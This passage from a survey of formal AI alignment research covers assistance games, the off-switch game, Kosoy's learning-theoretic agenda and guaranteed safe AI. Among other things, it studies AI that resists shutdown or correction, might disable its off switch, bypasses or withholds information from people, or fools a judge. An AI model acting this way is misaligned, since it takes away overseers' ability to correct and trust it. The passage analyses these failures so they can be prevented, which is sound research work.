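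*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe instruction-following tolerates more error than pursuing the right long-term goals does. An image classifier, for example, can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture. The paper concedes that an AI might find a harmful plan that its rules fail to forbid. It also argues that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.

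Under Carlsmith's approach, a formal theory would not have to define everything people value, but it would still have to define words such as "intended" and "manipulate". Suppose a company's written rules imply that its AI should lie about its safety if a terrorist questions it, and the writers never thought of this case. Carlsmith finds it hard to say what they intended. He thinks it is often enough to prevent clear cases of unintended behavior. For example, the writers would obviously object if the rules somehow implied killing everyone.

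A computer checking a proof can't rely on what is obvious, so someone would have to define harm exactly. They could define it to include only flagrant cases and prove that the AI never causes harm of that kind, though some researchers claim to have proved limits on how fully anyone can specify harm.

### Precise definitions that miss the meaning

An exact definition can fail to capture what people mean. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) raises this objection to any method that optimises a fixed formal target. Suppose developers define transparency as giving clear explanations and prove that their AI always does so. If the AI becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its reasoning, the proof remains valid, but the AI isn't transparent in the sense people care about. Similarly, an assistant might always get explicit consent only because it has learned to win so much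 trust that people approve things they would once have refused.

Spizzirri adds two older philosophical arguments. Data about what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose, since the same choice might come from a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Values such as liberty and equality may also have no common scale, in which case no set of weights for them is correct. A theory could leave some options unranked, but the AI would still have to choose among them.

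The argument about weights seems stronger against a complete theory of values than against a theory of safety. An incomplete ranking may not settle how an AI moderating a forum should balance free expression against users' safety, but it can still rule out publishing their passwords.

Spizzirri accepts fixed definitions for limited tools that people supervise, and doesn't claim to prove that every fixed definition must fail. In this account, the danger begins when a definition stops changing in response to the activity it governs. Leike's process allows for such change, and Carlsmith wants people to remain able to correct their AI systems. QACI is more exposed to this danger because its formula never changes, although the person answering the question could favour actions that leave later generations in charge.

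Allowing people to revise the definition of transparency makes verification harder, because a proof that a system meets one version may not apply to the next. Developers would need either a new proof after every revision or a theorem about how the system behaves when people revise the definition.

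## Assistance games as a formal definition of alignment

A formal definition of alignment can require a machine to serve a person's values while learning what they are, so the definition itself doesn't have to specify those values. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the alignment problem this way in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a two-player game. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

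Assistance games were first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants by watching what they do. A robot could learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but if it adopted that goal as its own, it would want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the owner acts as if the robot weren't there, so it doesn't account for teaching, such as showing the robot where the spare coffee is.

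### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this human wants.
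- R is the reward function, which turns a state, two actions and θ into a number.
- P₀ is the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

Both players know all of this except θ, which only the human sees. At each step, both act and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximizes expected total reward.

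Since the robot's reward depends on θ, it does better if it learns θ, so its designers don't have to make learning a separate goal. The human gains by teaching for the same reason. In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

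Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ is probably well below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

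Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, so the problem reduces to planning by a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state. The robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. Even this simpler problem is hard when there are many possible goals.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

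Suppose the robot estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the plan only if it was good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 12 = 3.84.

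| Robot's belief about the plan | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −12 | 0% | 1.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −12 | 20% | 1.2 | 0 | 3.84 |
| Certain of +10 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the robot has nothing to learn from the human, whose mistakes can only do harm, so it acts without asking. If the human errs 20% of the time, the robot already stops deferring once it is about 83% sure that the plan is good.

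Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad, because the human's decision carries information about what the human wants. If the human is fallible, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's mistakes, and sometimes it should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

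Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. An overly uncertain robot can't tell which plan to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. The robot's deference may also be temporary, because if it can learn about the human's goals in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's model is wrong

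The theorem requires the robot to have the right beliefs given its evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes part of this assumption explicit by assuming that both players know the distribution from which the plan's value is drawn. In practice, designers would have to specify that distribution, and they could get it wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it assigns the risky action a value of 54 when θ is 1.

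The robot treats the human's orders as evidence about θ. But a faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order changes what it does, including an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would do better never to switch such a robot on.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order fixes this example. The human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected reward of 0.9. However, the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can give a shutdown order if it can find one. Rewarding robots for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too. Carey also tried setting the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would expect from carrying on. That worked when avoiding the shutdown button reduced the robot's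 reward, but failed when avoiding it increased the reward even slightly.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that developers have verified. This seems right, because people need an off switch most when the other safeguards have failed. Developers would also have much less to prove about one small module than about the robot's entire model of what humans want.

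In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from imperfect orders. They found that some modelling errors are safer than others. A robot with a correct model did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than the always-obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than the one that always obeyed.

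They also proposed a way to detect missing features. A robot that chooses the preferences that best fit its orders should almost always agree with the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless, then checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action if each order had been its first. If it disagrees too often, it keeps obeying. This check helped robots with missing features and didn't hurt the others. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has other kinds.

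A robot can also be impossible to correct if it starts out too confident in the wrong goal, even when the right one is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side.

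The robot assumes that someone building the second shape would choose the side half the time. If it initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.3, seeing the person place a block on the side raises this to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The second shape still has the higher probability, so the robot adds the top block and completes the wrong shape. Had the person put a block on top instead, the robot would have become more confident in the second shape. Whenever the robot initially gives the second shape a probability above two-thirds, the person cannot prevent it from completing that shape.

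The robot can resolve this by treating the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning gives an optimal solution for games in which one move can identify each goal. Critics of such methods worry that people may not be signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the method still gives people more control, because the robot responds more strongly to their actions. The method can't help if the person's real goal is missing from the list.

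### Telling preferences from mistakes

To learn from someone's actions, the robot needs to know how that person's goals lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this link a planner. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, then p(R) is what the person does in each situation. An observer has to work out both p and R from this behaviour.

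Suppose a woman switches off her robot whenever it is about to smash a vase. She may want the vase intact and be acting sensibly, she may want it smashed and always do the opposite of what would achieve her goals, or she may want nothing and press the switch out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and watching her for longer wouldn't show which is right, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

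The difference matters in the off-switch game. If the robot in the earlier example thought the human always chose wrongly, it would expect her to block the good plan and allow the bad one. Deferring would have an expected value of 0.4 × −12 = −4.8, so the robot would ignore her and act.

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner makes the program hardly any longer, so simplicity can't rule out the explanation in which the woman wants the vase smashed.

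They also argue that the true explanation is probably longer than some absurd ones. It has to describe every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An explanation in which people want to do exactly what they do needs none of this detail. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language.

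Yet people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Designers could build some of them into a machine, and an assistance game already has a place for them in its model of the human. The result therefore doesn't refute the framework, but it leaves the definition incomplete until someone supplies a theory of human error, which data on behaviour alone can't provide.

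### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

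| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

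If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI ask less often rather than more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number, but when the person could see the full number, the best policy was for the AI to ask about only one of the two types of code.

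Full communication would solve the problem. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would run only compatible code and get an average payoff of 2, so the AI could always wait for permission. But partial communication can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changed it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

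Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person in these games can be harmful even when it gives the best result by the person's own reward function, because that function may not express everything the person cares about. They also consider a person who doesn't think about what the AI's question reveals. Giving that person more information can lead to worse decisions, so an AI pursuing the shared reward may have a reason to withhold information.

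### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain one point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each incorrect change.

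PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the team warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero's method of searching through possible moves. Its neural network outputs promising actions, the expected future reward, the probable block at each position in the finished house, and the person's probable next action. The search uses the last two outputs to simulate what might happen after each move.

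Training also required a simulated person. Simulated people that only maximised the reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Combining planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions, gave better results. The five people could see the plan of the house, so the researchers knew their goals and could learn how they pursued them. This avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but researchers can't look up people's goals outside a game.

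The table shows results with this simulated person. The second assistant learned to predict people's actions and then to imitate an expert human helper, much as language models learn from example answers.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

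Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

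This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants for problems with very many goals. It does little to answer the objections above, because the game has an exact reward function and every goal is a house the assistant can represent. The experiments also didn't include an off switch.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would get no reward for fooling the user. It could still get reward by fooling the judge, so the plan, like ARC's, needs a judge that the assistant can't deceive.

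### Learning to cooperate, with a guarantee

An optimal pair of policies is of little use if the two players can't agree on it beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

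The researchers compare their algorithms' total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs, too many to try. Over T rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

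This is the kind of theorem a formal theory of alignment needs, but its assumptions are demanding. The human, like the assistant, has to follow an algorithm. The assistant learns the true reward after every round, although in practice it might have only the person's opinion. The sequence of preferences also has to be fixed in advance, which excludes cases where the assistant changes what people want. The researchers proved fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

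### Which of Leike's requirements it meets

Assistance games clearly meet one of Leike's requirements by giving an exact definition of alignment, though not everyone accepts that definition. They partly meet the requirement about tasks that people can't judge. The reward depends on what the human wants, not on whether the human approves, so a hidden flaw in a security protocol lowers the robot's reward even if nobody notices it. But the robot still has to learn what counts as a flaw from a human who may not know.

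The framework allows for human mistakes if someone supplies a model of them, but it assumes the human has one consistent reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several people with competing goals to later work. The game assumes we already know which part of the world is the human and which is the robot. Its optimal solutions assume unlimited computation, so logical uncertainty doesn't arise. The off-switch game covers one aspect of embedded agency, since other players can stop the robot, but the robot's reasoning is still not part of the world it reasons about.

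Assistance games leave the problems of inner misalignment and robustness unsolved. The definition specifies what a robot should maximise, but a trained network such as AssistanceZero might have learned to pursue something else. Even an optimal policy only maximises average reward under the assumed distribution, so it can still cause rare disasters or fail when that distribution is wrong.

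## The learning-theoretic agenda: defining agents and their goals in mathematics

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, wants a theory that, unlike assistance games, provides a way to identify the human and treats the agent as part of the world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and then use it to design a provably aligned AI.

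### Why the programme begins with agents

Kosoy describes an agent as a system that builds models of the world and uses them to plan towards a goal. She worries about AI systems that plan towards bad goals, and proposes building an AI that plans towards a good one and protects people from the others. She argues that if designers don't understand some aspect of agency, their AI will either lack it and probably be too weak to protect anyone, or have it for reasons they can't explain and probably be misaligned. This argument is weaker for anyone who, like Carlsmith, would consider the problem handled if people could use AI safely for limited tasks.

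Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. It is also optimal only on average over all the worlds these programs describe, and people need an AI that does well in the actual world.

Learning theorists express that kind of guarantee as a regret bound. Regret is the reward that the best policy for the actual world would have earned, minus what the learner earned. If regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, the average loss is 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. For an AI that has to learn what its user wants, a regret bound would limit how much the user loses because the AI didn't know this at the start. It would also show whether the AI could learn the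 user's goals in a practical time.

Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it comes close to maximising the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's beliefs. The AI can do better than the user because it can update those beliefs on more evidence. An AI that started from very different beliefs might settle on a theory of the world that the user would never have accepted, and act on it with disastrous results.

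Some worlds allow no useful regret bound. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the first press is final. One button gives a reward of 1 every round forever and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it guesses wrong, its regret grows by 1 every round and it can't use what it has learned. One proposal is to start with actions people already know are safe and use them to discover other safe ones, but with a rich set of hypotheses an agent could never be fully sure that a new action was safe.

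Learning can also take far longer than the amount of information to be learned suggests. A password of 20 binary digits contains only 20 bits, but finding it by trial and error takes about half a million attempts on average.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

The agent is also part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. Other agents make this worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, she never finishes. A Bayesian agent, which spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world, can become confident in a wrong description if the right one isn't among those it considers.

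Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For each action x, a hypothesis h gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, h(x). The agent values the action by its worst expected reward over that set:

v(x) = min E_P[reward], over all P in h(x)

It then picks the action with the highest v.

Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits. Before each bit, it can guess, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or it can pass and get 0. The agent has two hypotheses:

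- Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits could be anything.
- Every even-numbered bit is 1, and the odd-numbered bits could be anything.

One of these hypotheses is true, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. On odd rounds, any guess could be wrong, so the agent passes. It also passes on the first even round, sees which hypothesis is true, and wins every even round after that. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 499. An agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start could guarantee 500, so the regret is 1.

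A Bayesian agent would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. If it thought each had a 60% chance of being 0, it would expect to gain 0.2 by guessing 0. But if those bits came from an opponent who could predict its guesses, it would lose every time.

Because of this caution, the infra-Bayesian agent would miss 500 easy points if all the odd-numbered bits happened to be 0. Its regret would still be 1, because regret here is measured only against what the true hypothesis guarantees. The agent could do better only if it also had a hypothesis that described the pattern.

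Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent abandon its own plans. In the next example, a fair coin lands heads or tails, and the agent gets to act only on heads. It can't rule out either of two models:

| | Risky action on heads | Safe action on heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Before the flip, planning to take the risk is worth 4 under the first model and 5 under the second, so it guarantees 4. Planning to play safe guarantees only 1.5. But if the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about tails, the risky action guarantees 0 and the safe one guarantees 3, so the agent changes its mind. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the agent would have earned on tails under each model. This adds 5 (half of 10) under the second model, so the comparison stays the same as before the flip and the agent follows its plan.

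In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment where some probabilities were unknown. It also did better on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. An agent that treats the prediction as fixed takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty. The infra-Bayesian agent can take into account that the prediction depends on its policy. But it handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment.

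### Regret bounds proved so far

Most of the theorems concern bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, like a gambler trying different slot machines. Kosoy proved regret bounds for hypotheses that give sets of distributions in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broader class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a small number of states, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Neither paper showed that a computer could do the learning in reasonable time.

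*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for a special case. The actions and outcomes are points in two balls, which can have many dimensions. Unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action, and an adversary can choose any outcome distribution that satisfies them. The learner keeps a region containing the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. It picks an action that would have a high guaranteed reward if the region were right. If the results fit the region, the reward is nearly as good as expected. If they don't, the learner enlarges the region, which it needs to do only a few times.

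Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm tried each action for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew as T^(2/3) over T rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T by ending a trial as soon as the results conflicted clearly enough with the region, and no algorithm can do much better than that rate. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the change reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

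Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Finding the best action is then hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where choosing the best action is easy but learning is hard.

These results show that an agent can learn efficiently in some worlds it can't fully describe. But they assume that the agent already knows how to calculate its reward from the outcome and that no action has lasting consequences. They therefore don't cover learning a person's goals or avoiding irreversible mistakes.

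### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI describes the world entirely through its own actions and observations, which is an awkward way to describe physics. A theory of particles may be short, but a theory of what a robot's camera will show also has to specify where the camera is and how its pixels depend on the particles. Describing the world this way also gives the camera too much importance, because a theory in which the laws of nature change when every pixel turns black is only slightly longer than the true one. The agent would therefore take seriously the possibility that covering its camera changes the laws of nature.

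Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with an agent's joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The agent can be unsure of the outputs as well as the physical state, since it can't run every program. The theory then uses a formula called the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different.

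Suppose a light has a 90% chance of being on if a program outputs 1, and a 20% chance if it outputs 0. If the agent has no idea what the program outputs, the 70-point difference means that, under the theory, there is at least a 70% chance that the universe is running the program. The other 30% is the part of the light's behaviour that could be the same whatever the output. This test requires uncertainty about the output, so under the theory the universe always counts as running a calculation whose answer everyone knows, such as 2 + 2.

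The agent locates itself by working out where the universe is running the agent's source code, and on which inputs. It may find one copy, several or none. Its goals are about which programs run and what they output, rather than what its sensors detect. This would allow an AI and a person to have the same goal even though they observe the world differently.

### Measuring how strongly a program pursues a goal

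To find agents among all the running programs, Kosoy measures how well a program G achieves a goal U compared with policies chosen at random:

g(G, U) = −log₂(share of random policies that achieve U at least as well as G)

If 1 in 1,024 random policies does at least as well, the measure is 10 bits.

This gives a possible answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Suppose only 1 in 1,024 random policies protects a vase at least as well as the woman does when she switches off her robot. The goal of keeping the vase intact scores 10 bits. The goal of smashing it scores 0, because every policy achieves that at least as well as she does. Having no goal also scores 0, because all policies tie.

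"Do exactly what this woman does" is harder to rule out, since she achieves it perfectly and almost no random policy would. Kosoy therefore subtracts the length of the goal's shortest description, but this isn't enough if all policies are equally likely. If the woman makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices and it takes 300 bits to describe how she makes them, this goal scores 1,000 − 300 = 700, probably more than any sensible one. Giving simpler policies more weight fixes this. If a policy that takes 300 bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, copying her scores about 300 − 300 = 0.

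The measure still assumes that people are fairly good at pursuing their goals. If someone always makes the same mistake, its result could be mistaken for something they want. Kosoy attributes most irrational behaviour to noise or to limits on computation and information, and points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational. But she acknowledges that the method can probably infer a goal exactly only from someone who already pursues it perfectly, which would leave an AI nothing to improve. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal, apart from minor differences. The conjecture was false as first stated, though another version might be true.

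### The alignment protocol

Kosoy originally called her protocol PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from running. The later version, physicalist superimitation, identifies the user differently. To superimitate someone is to pursue the same goals as that person, but much more effectively. In the simplest version, the AI's objective has five steps:

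1. For each hypothesis about the universe, work out which programs are running and which of them are agents.
2. Identify the user by looking for an agent that the AI affects, and that affects the AI, almost immediately. For example, the AI might start in a room where the user can read its screen and it can see the user through a camera.
3. Discard any hypothesis with no such user, or with more than one.
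4. Infer the user's utility function from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to calculate the utility.

Treating the user as a program lets the AI consider what the user would do in situations that never happened. Because the AI uses only the user's past, it has no reason to change what the user wants.

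Kosoy suggests replacing the average in the last step with a bargain between the possible users that maximises the product of their gains. If one plan gives two users gains of 9 and 1 and another gives each of them 4, the first has the higher total, but the second has the higher product (16 instead of 9), so the bargain favours the second. She does not work out the case of several actual users.

This is an informal specification of what the AI should optimise, and nobody has an algorithm for it. Kosoy thinks it is the only proposal with a convincing account of how to prevent inner misalignment. That account depends on the AI's starting beliefs.

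### Hostile hypotheses

An AI that prefers simple hypotheses could fall for a deception that Paul Christiano described. It might consider a universe in which powerful beings simulate it to influence the real world. The simulators can make the AI's situation easy to describe, while the true theory has to specify where the AI's camera is. If this takes 20 extra bits, the AI will start out thinking that the simulation is about a million times more likely than the true theory. The simulators can copy reality faithfully until a critical moment, then show the AI something that makes it take an irreversible action in their favour. This can happen even if the simulators don't exist, as long as the AI believes in them and predicts what they would want.

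Physicalism removes much of the advantage of such hypotheses, because the true theory no longer needs a separate rule to locate the camera. The protocol also discards any hypothesis in which it can't find a user, so the simulation would have to include the user as well as the AI. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence will reach similar conclusions. If so, the AI would believe in the simulation only about as much as the user did.

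The simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, so Kosoy suggests making the detector recognise crude copies too. But the conjecture about agreement is informal and unproved, and it helps only if people reason as physicalists, which she considers unclear.

### Why the agent can't object to a computation

The theory can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because some undiscovered detail of the universe might depend on that program. An agent that assumes the worst therefore treats any computation it dislikes as running no matter how the agent acts, so the dislike can't affect its choices. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent can never prefer that a computation not run.

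For example, the agent couldn't prefer a universe without a simulation of someone in agony to an otherwise identical universe that contained one. It would always rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome, though most people can imagine worse ones. Kosoy calls this constraint by far the biggest problem with the framework.

Kosoy has considered several replies. People may not be physicalist agents, in which case the theory must be extended to cover them. The formalism may be wrong. People who would choose death over suffering may really be unsure that death is the end. Or perhaps we should accept the principle, strange as it seems. She also argues that the principle might cause little harm in practice, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run bad computations. This is limited reassurance, since an AI might simulate suffering people as a by-product of planning and not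 count that against the plan. In a later review of her 2023 overview, she reported a proposed solution, which she had published only as a brief note.

### How far this is from trained networks

The measure of goal-directedness relies on shortest descriptions, which no algorithm can compute in general. Applying the theory to a real system would require approximations, and researchers would have to show that the guarantees still held with them. Kosoy suggests in her overview that transformers may already learn in roughly the way her theory requires, favouring simple hypotheses that are rich enough to describe the world and need little enough computation to be practical. But she considers research on this a low priority, partly because many others study deep learning and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

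Kosoy plans to finish most of the theory of agents first, then formalise the protocol under unrealistic assumptions and gradually relax them. An intermediate goal is a design that people could build if all work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a hundred years. Few people work on this. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she sought funding for a third researcher at her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

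Kosoy hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence based on computational superimitation, apparently the protocol's successor. Before that, she wants the theory developed much further and its assumptions tested extensively, both in theory and by building smaller models and studying them with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, she hopes to go ahead only if other developers are about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause, leaving no time for stronger evidence. She would support a worldwide moratorium that included her own group, but without one she doesn't promise to wait for academics everywhere to agree.

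## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

Kosoy wants an AI that works out what its user wants and pursues it safely. A less demanding plan is to let an AI of any design propose actions, and to carry out only those that pass a mathematical safety check. The check needs a model of the world that people can trust, but no theory of agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of such proposals.

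### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that other people can audit.

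For example, an AI might propose a schedule for the power stations on a national grid. The world model would contain equations for the grid and a range of possible demand. The specification might require the chance of any line overloading to stay below one in a million. Operators would use a schedule only if the verifier showed that it met this limit, and they wouldn't need to know how the AI produced it.

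Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet the standards of other safety-critical industries. They note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They think testing can't provide this sort of assurance for advanced AI, partly because powerful AI will create situations that nobody has tested.

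"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of building each part of the framework by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three parts have separate scales, so level 4 on one scale doesn't correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
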